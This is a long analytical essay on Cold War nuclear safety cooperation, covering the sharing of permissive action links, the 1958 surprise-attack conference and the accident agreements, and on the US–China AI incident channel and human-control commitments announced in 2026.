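The Soviet record is less clear. The Soviet Union began keeping armed missiles in silos at about the time it is believed to have introduced locks, but Podvig links the shift to missiles that could stay ready for long periods and to a high-level decision to build a force that could survive an attack and strike back. Locks may have made Soviet leaders more comfortable with armed missiles, but they were probably not the reason for the shift. Sharing locks is worthwhile only if the danger from each weapon falls by more than the number of weapons on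 alert rises.

Explaining the locks could also help someone defeat them. Soviet troops might have captured American bombs in a European war, and detailed knowledge of the locks would then have been valuable. This risk was a weak reason to hide the general idea, because a good lock still works when people know it exists. It was a stronger reason to protect the details of later locks, whose strength depends partly on where engineers put them and what happens when someone tampers with them.

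Ding also describes the worry that sharing locks could encourage proliferation. Help with locks could signal that Washington accepts a country's nuclear weapons, and other governments might conclude that the penalties for building a bomb do not last. Recognition as a nuclear power has value in itself, even if a government seems unlikely to start a weapons programme just to receive a lock. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all sought that recognition, and Agnew's policy would have given it to each of them in turn.

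Finally, helping a rival with its nuclear weapons carries political risk at home. Opponents can easily attack a president for it, and voters never see any accident it prevents.

A country offered this help may also refuse it. New York Times reporters David Sanger and William Broad wrote in a 2007 article, which Ding cites, that Pakistani officials suspected an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The hotline negotiators had avoided a similar problem by using a cipher machine that anyone could buy, but warhead locks are not sold commercially.

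### Ding's four cases

Ding thinks that studies of these motives overlook cases where a government wants to help but can't, because the technology is hard to pass on safely. Complex devices involve tacit knowledge, which people cannot fully write down and must learn by working together. These devices are also closely tied to the weapon's design. An American engineer giving advice must work out what the other side needs without asking too much about its warheads, and explain a solution without revealing American warhead designs. Ding argues that engineers can do this only if they already know and trust each other from regular technical cooperation. Sharing a simple device doesn't require such a relationship, because the other side mostly needs to learn the idea.

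Ding tests the argument on four cases, using archives and interviews with people who took part:

| Case | Technology | Contact between weapons engineers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic | Very little | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Visits, then a narrow official programme | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Regular, over many years | Shared |

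The first case, the Soviet one, is the easiest to explain with Ding's theory. The locks were simple, so a speech and a few conversations were enough to convey the idea. Soviet engineers knew how to build switches and could design a version to fit their own weapons.

By the time of the Russian case, safety devices had become much more complicated, but American and Russian scientists had begun to work together. After the Soviet Union broke up, its weapons laboratories were short of money and nuclear material was in real danger of being stolen. American laboratories began working directly with their Russian counterparts in 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed the agreement behind the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, under which specialists from both countries discussed how to keep warheads safe and secure. They agreed beforehand what was off limits, and discussed procedures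 and general methods more than particular designs.

The two sides had also been doing basic physics together, including fusion research that used explosives to generate powerful electrical pulses. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, helped set up the exchanges with both Russia and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he says that such research is always the best place to start, because it builds trust and can open the way to more sensitive subjects. His account of Russia fits Ding's theory closely.

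In 1982, before the years Ding studies, Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts asked for American help with PALs, and he took the request back to Washington. Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

Contacts continued anyway. Five senior Chinese weapons scientists came to Los Alamos in 1988, and a group of Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990. Three of the five Americans worked in intelligence analysis, which the Chinese knew or could guess. Engineers who visit a rival's laboratory to build trust also collect information about it.

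In 1994, Hecker's laboratory concluded from these meetings that the Chinese had built their weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe by careful handling. The weapons did not seem to be "one-point safe". A weapon is one-point safe if an accident that sets off its conventional explosive at a single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The Chinese also did not seem to be using the newer explosives that are much harder to set off by accident.

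To help much with either problem, an American would have had to talk about how to design a warhead, and better design can serve more than one purpose. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues spent a week at the main Chinese weapons laboratory. Their hosts said they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. China carried out a test that same week without telling the visitors. According to a recent history by Hui Zhang of Harvard, which Hecker cites, the test proved the principles of more advanced warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile.

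Hecker proposed cooperation on weapons safety, which had particularly interested the Chinese scientists, but the State Department limited the programme to non-proliferation and the protection of nuclear material. Officials from six parts of the government supervised it, and most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The American scientists could not follow up on the research they had discussed with their hosts and lost touch with the weapons designers. They hoped that success with less sensitive work would lead back to weapons safety. In June 1998 the two countries held a joint demonstration in Beijing of ways to guard and account for nuclear material, but the programme ended the next year.

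The laboratory contacts ended after a House committee under Christopher Cox issued a report accusing China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. A separate panel of experts agreed that China had obtained secret information by spying and that this had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to help design its own warheads than to copy American ones. It recommended weighing the value of laboratory contacts for safety and weapons control, advice that Hecker complains the government ignored. Hecker has a stake in the matter because Los Alamos was at the centre of the accusations, but the panel had no such stake.

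Pakistan became an open nuclear power with its tests of May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. Sanger and Broad reported that the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with aid that included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. Many government experts also wanted to offer permissive action links (PALs). Others replied that the law forbade it or that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, and the United States never made the offer.

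This fits Ding's distinction quite well. Sharing night-vision goggles reveals nothing about anyone's warheads, and a soldier can learn to use them in an afternoon. American and Pakistani weapons engineers had no history of working together, so nobody on either side could easily have judged how much to disclose about a lock.

### Other explanations for the same cases

Another explanation is that politics decided all four cases and the technology mattered little. The United States had good relations with Russia in 1994, but it was suspicious of China and had sanctions on Pakistan.

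Sanctions only partly explain why the United States did not share the locks with Pakistan or China, because in both cases another obstacle remained after sanctions eased. The United States lifted the sanctions imposed on Pakistan for its 1998 tests soon after September 2001, when it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan. It then had a strong reason to secure Pakistan's weapons and was already paying for other security measures, yet it still withheld the locks. The killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989 led to American sanctions on China and delayed the visit to Lop Nur by a year, but laboratory contacts recovered, and by 1994 the State Department was approving an official programme.

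The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a stronger argument against helping Pakistan than against helping China. It forbids the nuclear powers to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a device before 1967. Pakistan does not qualify, so a cautious lawyer could object to any help with its warheads, even with a lock. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and does qualify, although it did not join the treaty until 1992. The treaty also forbids giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, but a lock is not a weapon, and China already controlled its own weapons. The Energy Department's answer to Agnew therefore looks legally weak. Officials may have cited the treaty because they already wanted to refuse.

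Still, the refusal fits poorly with Ding's argument. Officials at headquarters refused quickly, before any engineer had tried to explain a lock and found it too difficult or too revealing. The refusal also came before 1990, when the period Ding covers begins. A study of China that began with the first known request would put more weight on law and politics.

The Cox Report explains why the two sides could not restart their cooperation, but not why the United States had held back weapons safety technology during most of the 1990s, since Washington had already narrowed the programme four years before the report. The Chinese government broke off contact with the American laboratories, and when Hecker tried to revive the programme in 2004, a Chinese general required an American official to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and that it had benefited both countries. The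 Bush administration could have accepted the first condition but not the second, because the Cox Report had persuaded too many people that only China had gained. Chinese weapons scientists had also been humiliated, because even friends and relatives believed they had stolen their achievements. Engineers on both sides knew each other by then and wanted to work together, but that did not overcome these obstacles.

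Hecker's account raises a deeper problem for the theory. Ding says that complex technology didn't reach China because engineers lacked close cooperation. But Washington had restricted that cooperation for political reasons. If suspicion of China caused both the lack of cooperation and the refusal to share, the lack of cooperation may not have mattered much by itself. Ding can answer that politics often works this way, by stopping engineers from building trust years before anyone asks for a lock. That is plausible, but it makes technical cooperation part of a political explanation rather than an alternative to one.

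The table also exaggerates the difference in American behaviour. "Sharing" PALs with the Soviet Union meant telling it that coded locks were possible. By the 1990s China and Pakistan knew this too, because it had been public for thirty years and anyone could read it in McNaughton's speech. By the standard of the 1960s, the United States had therefore shared PALs with them as well. It did not help them build a modern lock, but it never gave the Soviet Union that help either.

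RAND says the lock case shows how earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, although it suspects that for AI, incident reporting may be a safer subject than technical help. The lesson about contact fits the 1990s better than the 1960s, because the evidence that long acquaintance helps comes from Russia. The earlier disclosure to the Soviet Union needed hardly any contact, which, according to Ding's theory, is why it worked.

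Russia is also the only one of the four cases in which the United States shared complex technology, and the circumstances were unusual. The Cold War had just ended, and Russia's laboratories needed money that Congress was willing to provide. Both sides feared theft. Hecker stresses that Americans and Russians met as equals. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had carried out about 45. Equals both have secrets to protect and less to gain from each other's, so both have reason to respect the limits. Any of these differences could explain the success, and a single case cannot show which ones mattered. Ding mentions that the United States also helped Britain and France, but both were allies, so their cases do not settle the question.

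Although the entry for China is "withheld", the United States taught China a good deal about measuring and guarding nuclear material while refusing to discuss locks. From 1984 Chinese specialists attended courses at American laboratories, and by July 1994 five had finished extended stays there. Hecker says that this group became the foundation of China's system for keeping track of its nuclear material. They learned a technical subject by working alongside people who already knew it, as Ding would predict. But it was also the subject that Washington permitted, and it reveals far less about warheads than a lock does.

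Russia may have given China the help that the United States refused. Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and by 1994 Hecker's group suspected that Russia had helped with PALs. If so, two years of contact may have been enough for such help once both governments approved. But the suspicion has never been confirmed, and China made at least one major safety improvement in its own programme. It claimed that its last nuclear test, in July 1996, showed that its devices could use the less sensitive explosives they had lacked two years before.

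Ding's theory is therefore most convincing on what engineers need once their governments let them talk, and explains less about why governments do so. American cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes resumed in the 2000s and led to a joint training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. Official work on nuclear security has since stopped, so a Chinese weapons engineer who wanted American advice on a lock today would have few people to ask. In July 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and two Chinese organisations brought experts from both countries together at the centre for an unofficial dialogue. NTI (2026) describes such meetings as a rare opportunity.

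## Why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed

The American and Soviet governments had to give permission before their engineers could discuss weapon locks or their admirals could write rules for ships. Scholars disagree about why they gave it while building thousands of weapons against each other. Some stress that each country could destroy the other. Others point to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, ideas that spread among officials and scientists, the bargaining of the early 1970s, or how little the agreements required either side to give up. These explanations overlap, but they predict cooperation at different times, so the dates of the successes and failures provide a rough test.

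### A common interest between enemies

In the 1950s most people who worked on disarmament thought it could only follow better relations between the superpowers, or that it would produce them. Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), recalls that it then seemed odd to suggest that Washington and Moscow had military interests in common. Anyone who said so risked sounding soft on communism. Even the liberals who mocked President Eisenhower's rhetoric complained that he was not building up American forces fast enough.

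Schelling argued in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (1960, reprinted 2005) that a Soviet gain was not always an American loss, because both countries could lose a war that neither wanted. Both therefore had an interest in avoiding false alarms, panic and loss of control, and in not letting a third country draw them into a war. This interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". Schelling thought that pretending to trust each other might even hinder talks, since each government had to admit that it feared an attack before the two could discuss how to make one less likely.

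Much of the danger came from the advantage of striking first. Suppose both governments prefer peace, but whichever attacks first can destroy most of the other's weapons on the ground. If one government starts to think war is likely, it expects to be attacked if it doesn't strike first, so it may decide to strike even though it prefers peace. When it readies its forces, the other side sees the preparations and reasons the same way. A false alarm is most dangerous when both sides already think like this.

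But Schelling wrote in another 1960 essay, which appeared in Air & Space Forces Magazine, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." So besides preventing accidents, governments needed forces that could safely wait before acting, and some way to reassure each other after a mishap.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to examine when rivals will cooperate. In this game, each of two players does better by cheating, but both lose if both cheat. Rivals are more likely to cooperate when being cheated does them little harm, when cooperating benefits both of them a lot, and when each expects the other to cooperate. The accident agreements meet the first condition unusually well. For example, if Moscow had ignored the hotline, Washington would have lost little more than its share of the cable rent.

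A common interest does not seem to have been enough to make the two governments agree. By the late 1950s, both had hydrogen bombs and bombers that could reach the other's territory, but when they tried to reach an agreement in 1958, they failed.

### The surprise-attack conference of 1958

The two sides seemed close in principle. In May 1955 the Soviet Union admitted in a disarmament plan that a country could make nuclear weapons secretly despite any inspection. It proposed stationing inspectors at fixed ground posts to watch for the large preparations an attack would need. Two months later Eisenhower offered his "open skies" plan for inspection from the air, and he later suggested combining the two plans. The journalist William Frye, who tells this history in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), found it strange that so much apparent agreement had led to so little serious negotiation.

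Ten countries, five from each alliance, met in Geneva on 10 November 1958. American officials had prepared for what the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) called "discussions (not negotiations)" among experts, and wanted to study how inspectors might detect an attack. The Soviet side wanted to negotiate political measures, including troop cuts in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. Soviet commentary in the files of the CIA (1958) even criticized the American delegate for speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack instead of "preventing" it.

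The delegates never agreed on an agenda, and they went home on 18 December. The Press' *Conference at Geneva* (1958) reports that Vassily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, accused the West of turning the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" by seeking control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information. The Soviet side wanted to resume on 5 January, but the Western governments would not name a date, and the conference never met again.

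Frye thought the quarrel over technical and political talks was ridiculous in retrospect, and suspected that secrecy was the real obstacle. American military planners could learn a great deal from aerial photographs of the Soviet Union, while Soviet planners could already learn much about the United States from its newspapers. Secrecy was also worth more to Moscow in 1958 than it would be later. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed it was far ahead in long-range missiles, although it had hardly any ready to fire. Inspectors would have exposed the bluff and might have shown American bombers where to find the few missiles it had. Schelling recognised that a government that reveals its true strength may give up a bargaining advantage, and that the evidence proving how many weapons it has may also show where they are.

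The conference also came at a bad time. On the day it opened, Khrushchev demanded in a speech that the Western occupation of Berlin end, and on 27 November he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new arrangement. Secrecy may therefore not have been the only reason the conference failed. Still, the failure shows that two countries can both fear a surprise attack and not agree on a safeguard against it, if one of them thinks the safeguard would make it more vulnerable to attack.

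### Was mutual vulnerability necessary?

The main attempts at cooperation came under very different conditions:

| Period | Long-range nuclear forces | Relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | United States far ahead | Bad, with a crisis over Berlin beginning | Surprise-attack conference fails |
| 1962–63 | United States far ahead | Improving after the Cuban crisis | Lock disclosures and hotline |
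| 1971–72 | Near parity | Détente | Agreements on nuclear accidents and incidents at sea |
| 1983–84 | Near parity | Very bad | Agreement to improve the hotline |
| 1987–89 | Near parity | Improving quickly | Risk Reduction Centers, launch notices and other measures |

The two countries clearly did not need equal forces to reach agreement. The nuclear researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen estimate that in 1963, when the hotline opened, the United States had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more long-range missile launchers, though the United States still had more warheads on its forces.

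It is harder to say whether both sides needed a second-strike capability to reach agreement. The United States certainly had one in 1963. It is debatable whether the Soviet Union did, because its missile force was small and easy to hit, but no president could have ignored the American estimate of what Soviet retaliation might do.

A country can also have good reason to worry about its rival's accidents long before the rival has a secure second strike. One stray missile can destroy a city whether or not the rest of the force could survive an attack. A government whose missiles are easy to destroy may be more dangerous during a false alarm, because it fears losing them if it waits. Schelling's argument therefore gave Washington a reason to reassure Moscow while the Soviet force was still weak, when Soviet commanders were under the most pressure to launch early.

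Both countries probably had to be somewhat vulnerable before they would agree, although there is little evidence for this. They made no accident agreements while only the United States had the bomb. In 1946 the United States offered to put all atomic energy under an international authority and eventually destroy its own bombs. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw it as a way to keep the Soviet Union from ever getting a bomb. But the plan was far more ambitious than a hotline, so we can't infer from its failure whether a modest measure would have failed too.

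Vulnerability alone was certainly not enough to produce an agreement. The United States was already exposed to Soviet bombers when the 1958 conference collapsed. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union made its ability to retaliate much more secure by building hundreds of missiles in protected silos. It still took more than two years to accept Johnson's proposal for naval talks. Mutual vulnerability gave both governments a lasting reason to cooperate, but it does not explain why they agreed when they did.

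### The Cuban crisis and the spread of ideas

The Cuban missile crisis is the most obvious explanation for the 1963 hotline agreement. According to the historian Arthur Schlesinger, whom Jervis quotes, Kennedy felt urgency near the end of the crisis less because he doubted Khrushchev's intentions than because he feared human error somewhere down the chain of command. The hotline was clearly a response to the late arrival of letters during the crisis.

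People had already suggested a direct line before the crisis, and Kennedy had ordered the first weapon locks four months before it. Afterward, Moscow stopped tying better communications to a general disarmament plan. The crisis seems to have made a delayed agreement urgent, which is a smaller effect than the usual story suggests but still an important one.

The Cuban missile crisis does not explain the later agreements very well. Eight years passed between the hotline and the promise to report nuclear accidents. The Thule crash of 1968, the collisions at sea and other alarming events came closer to those negotiations, and each made the relevant danger harder to ignore. But shocks did not reliably lead to action. No new agreement came for years after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, while a reporting convention followed five months after Chernobyl.

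Scholars who emphasise learning focus on what officials had come to believe before such a shock. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye examines five areas of the nuclear relationship, including keeping weapons under control. He found no general set of rules governing superpower security, but he thought that rules in particular areas did restrain both governments. His argument concerns both interests and how people came to understand them. A government may have been in danger from accidental war for years before its officials recognised that the enemy shared the danger.

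Emanuel Adler, also a political scientist, made a stronger claim in 1992, arguing that a small group of American strategists and scientists had worked out the idea of arms control, carried it into government under Kennedy and passed it to Soviet counterparts through meetings such as Pugwash. The American half of this story is easy to support. Jerome Wiesner, staff director of the American delegation in 1958, led the editorial board of the 1960 Daedalus issue and then became Kennedy's science adviser. Kissinger was on the same board and discussed the accident agreement with Dobrynin a decade later. John McNaughton, who described the locks in public in 1962, had taught at Harvard while Schelling was there.

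The strategists' writing also came before the policies. In 1960 Schelling suggested that the two governments arrange in advance, even crudely, who would contact whom after an accident or false alarm, and what reassurance each could ask for. The hotline and the 1971 agreement did part of this. He also wanted Soviet observers stationed around the United States, ready to report home quickly if Moscow needed to know that the Americans were calm. Neither government adopted this idea, which would have required each to let the other's officers watch its forces. Officials had learned from the strategists, but they chose the less demanding proposals.

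The failed conference may also have taught them something. Schelling attributed much of the change in thinking about arms control to the attention given to surprise attack, and the editor of Daedalus wrote that nobody could have assembled such a collection of papers a year earlier.

Adler's account is weaker on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union proposed its inspection posts in 1955, well before American strategists published most of this work, so Soviet leaders did not need the strategists to explain that surprise attack was a shared problem. In 1970 Semenov asked for more cooperation against accidents than the Americans wanted. Soviet officials may have learned particular concepts from American colleagues, but their files rarely show how. An official might also have cited an American idea to support something the leadership already wanted.

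### Détente and the low price of the agreements

Détente explains the timing of the 1971 and 1972 agreements better than vulnerability or the Cuban missile crisis does. The Soviet leaders wanted the United States to treat them as equals and to accept the division of Europe. Nixon wanted help in ending the Vietnam War and was also improving relations with China, which made Moscow more anxious about being left out. Both governments wanted results to show at a summit. The agreement on accidents was ready while limits on weapons were still in dispute, so signing it in September 1971 let them show progress.

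The same bargaining could have let other disputes block the agreements. The accident agreements mostly avoided another problem, which Schelling had predicted for small measures. Any single measure is likely to favour one side, so it might look too unfair to sign on its own, whereas the advantages tend to cancel out in a package of many. The hotline favoured neither side very much, and negotiators could drop any proposal that gave one side an advantage, as they dropped the Soviet proposal for fixed distances at sea. Schelling's point applies better to limits on weapons, because the two countries relied on different kinds.

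Frye gave two conditions for disarmament during a cold war: no step could weaken one side relative to the other, and each side had to be sure that the other was complying. After nearly 15 years of negotiations, only a ban on nuclear tests had seemed to both sides to meet these conditions, and critics disputed even that. A hotline easily meets the first condition and barely needs to meet the second, because a government gains almost nothing by cheating on it. The agreements on accidents and naval conduct required more, but neither agreement reduced forces or opened bases to inspectors.

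This was consistent with what the new strategists meant by arms control. Schelling's *The Future of Arms Control* (1961) describes it as collaboration between potential enemies to make war less likely or reduce its cost, and allows that it might not reduce arms at all. A general could therefore oppose every limit on missiles and still support that kind of agreement without contradiction.

How little the measures required of each government helps to explain which ones succeeded. It does not by itself explain the timing, because a telegraph line would have required just as little in 1958. Nor does it show that the measures were worth much, since governments sign such agreements partly because they require so little. The 1971 duty to report accidents was easy to accept mainly because each side could decide for itself when the duty applied.

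### How a rival can cancel the gain

A calculation with invented numbers shows when making a rival's weapons safer helps both sides and when it does not. Suppose two countries each keep 100 nuclear weapons on alert, and each weapon has a 0.01% chance per year of an accident that starts a war. Each country then has about a 1% chance per year of starting a war by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so is just under 2%, because 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199. Each government faces all of that risk but controls only the half that comes from its own weapons.

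One country now shares a safeguard that halves the rival's chance of an accident per weapon. The rival's yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the joint risk falls from 2% to about 1.5%. Over ten years, the chance of an accidental war drops from about 18% to 14%. If the rival then puts 200 weapons on alert, both yearly risks return to their earlier levels. With 150 weapons, half of the gain would remain.

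Sharing a safeguard requires very little trust. The rival has its own reason to use it, because an accidental war would kill its people too. The country sharing the safeguard must predict how many weapons the rival will keep on alert, but it can partly check this by watching airfields and missile bases. A hostile rival with a stable force may therefore be a better partner than a friendlier one that is about to expand its force.

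The example also shows when relative gains matter, meaning how much one side benefits compared with its rival. At first, both countries gain half a percentage point of safety, so neither gets ahead. After the rival doubles its alert force, the accident risk returns to its original level, but the rival has twice as many weapons ready to fire. The country that shared the safeguard is now worse off than if it had not shared it. A government might therefore reasonably refuse to share even if it accepts that accidents threaten both sides.

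Leaders taking more risks can cancel the gain, just as more weapons can. Jervis argues that leaders who thought confrontations were safe would feel freer to start them, and would have to act more boldly to frighten an opponent. In the invented example, if the safeguard made leaders willing to enter one extra crisis every ten years, each with a 5% chance of war, the annual risk would rise by an average of 0.5 percentage points, cancelling the whole benefit. Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin recognised in 1961 that making total war less likely might make local wars more likely, but thought this trade-off could be reasonable.

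Jervis expected the problem to arise only when weapons had become very safe, and there is little sign that the superpowers reached that point during the Cold War. He wrote in 1991 that they had gone more than 25 years without a major crisis between them, though the nuclear alert of October 1973 makes this debatable. The Soviet Union did put many more weapons on alert after 1963, but it had strong military reasons to do so, and no evidence connects the increase to the hotline.

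The calculation also treats the two countries' accidents as separate events, but one side's alarm may lead the other to raise its own alert, which makes a second mistake more likely. A safeguard for the rival would then be worth more than the calculated value. Neither government knew its own true risk of accidents, let alone its rival's, so nobody could have done the calculation with real numbers.

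### Did the agreements only reflect good relations?

Sceptics think this explanation gives too much weight to how the agreements were designed. They argue that the superpowers signed agreements when relations were good and ignored them when relations were bad. The two governments agreed to the hotline during the thaw after the Cuban missile crisis, signed the 1971 and 1972 agreements during détente, and signed most of the others after Gorbachev took power. There is no sign that either government sent the notice that the 1971 agreement seemed to call for when false alarms occurred in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

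Jervis gives this view some support, although he accepts much of Schelling's theory. He wrote in 1991 that the recent success of arms control owed more to changes inside the Soviet Union than to ingenuity or shifts in the balance of power. He also thought that theorists had exaggerated the danger of inadvertent war. States usually fight over political aims, and he found it hard to name a war that both sides would have wanted to undo as soon as it began. Vulnerable weapons cause little danger between states with good enough relations, and making weapons safer may not prevent a war if relations are bad enough.

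That is a fair warning about war in general, but it is less reassuring about nuclear weapons. Earlier governments that got into a fight by accident often had weeks to stop, while a missile crew might have minutes. A few decades without an inadvertent nuclear war are also a short record for judging how likely one is.

The early 1980s are a better test of whether the agreements depended on good relations. In January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a new treaty limiting long-range weapons, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The two navies still held their yearly review in Moscow that May. In November 1983 the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles as new American missiles arrived in Europe, and the talks on long-range weapons stopped soon afterwards. The two governments kept negotiating improvements to the hotline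 and signed an agreement in July 1984.

In these cases, the same two governments suspended limits on weapons and kept up measures against accidents in the same months, which is hard to explain if the agreements simply followed the political mood. The concessions each agreement required explain the difference better. A naval review gave each side a chance to complain about the other, and a faster hotline could help a government that expected more crises. Neither required a leader to accept fewer missiles in a deal with an enemy that had just behaved badly.

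Governments also had the most to lose by admitting to a faulty warning system when relations were worst, which helps explain the silence after the false alarms. The sceptics are therefore right that the reporting duty failed in the conditions it was meant for, but wrong to say the same of the hotline and the naval agreement.

There is less evidence that the agreements improved relations more widely. Schelling compared such measures to the hostages that ancient rulers exchanged while they still hated each other, and imagined that a little affection might develop in later generations. American and Soviet naval officers became franker with each other, but their meetings did not stop the Soviet government from invading Afghanistan or the American government from starting a large military build-up. Gorbachev's policies changed the relationship far more than any of the accident agreements had,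 and the agreements played no obvious part in bringing him to power.

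## What the United States and China have agreed on AI incidents

The Cold War agreements that survived bad relations required little of either government, and the commitments the United States and China have made on AI require even less. By 5 December 2026, the two governments had promised a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary said their presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. Neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident or which office would receive a warning.

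### Early talks, 2024 to May 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. Ruhl wrote soon afterwards that diplomats would have to find practical measures quickly if the meetings were to lead to more than talk. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They set up no way to verify this, but the promise was easy to make because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine.

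Karson and Koh recount that after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up a government dialogue on AI. More specifically, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and expected talks on it within four to eight weeks. Trump said the leaders had discussed "guardrails".

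The follow-up was slow. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two governments did not formalise the dialogue in May. Its first session was four months later, and China's list of what the leaders agreed in September does not mention a protocol.

### The statements of September 2026

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. The United States proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, though Bessent did not tell reporters how this would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

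Attaching AI to the trade talks gave it the attention of two senior officials who already met often. It also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

The two presidents spoke about AI very differently that week. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Hours later, Xi stood next to him at the White House and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) interprets the New York talks as an early sign that the administration's private diplomacy did not match its public position.

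The leaders did not sign a joint text on AI, but their governments published separate accounts that match almost word for word on the subject. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. In both, the governments set up a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

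The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The two texts also use different names for the technology. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the White House as saying that both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

This probably matters little for now, because the Trump administration uses SI as a new name for AI. But most researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. A government that wanted to keep quiet about an embarrassing failure could therefore argue that an ordinary coding agent was not superintelligent and so fell outside the agreement. That argument would be harder to make under the Chinese wording.

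The governments also disagree about what the dialogue should lead to. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Both positions would allow a direct line between Washington and Beijing.

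The Chinese statement ends with an agreement between the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the statement gave few details. The memorandum could matter for AI because officers may be better placed than diplomats to explain why a military drone went off course.

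China has not used the existing defence telephone line in some crises, but Ruhl cites reports that it worked at least once, in 2020, when American officials used it to reassure Chinese commanders who feared a surprise attack. A memorandum between the two militaries could make such calls more routine, but there is no public sign that they had signed it by early December.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

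Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times reported that, besides the exchange of testing methods, he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which closely follows the Treasury's text, says the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that he gave no date for opening the channel.

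Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency, covers the same speech. It describes the subject as artificial intelligence and repeats Bessent's point about shared risks and misunderstandings, but leaves out the testing methods and the alert channel, perhaps only because of the article's length. The Chinese statement of September does not mention testing either, so the public evidence for that part of the plan comes from American sources.

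Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting lasted about an hour. Back in Washington, Bessent told a television interviewer that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called this one of the trip's main achievements.

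The scope of the agreement is unclear from Bessent's own words, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the last might require only that a person approve the operation at the start.

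Human involvement is also a weaker standard than the human control that Biden and Xi had affirmed for nuclear weapons. An officer who accepts a machine's recommendation after a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

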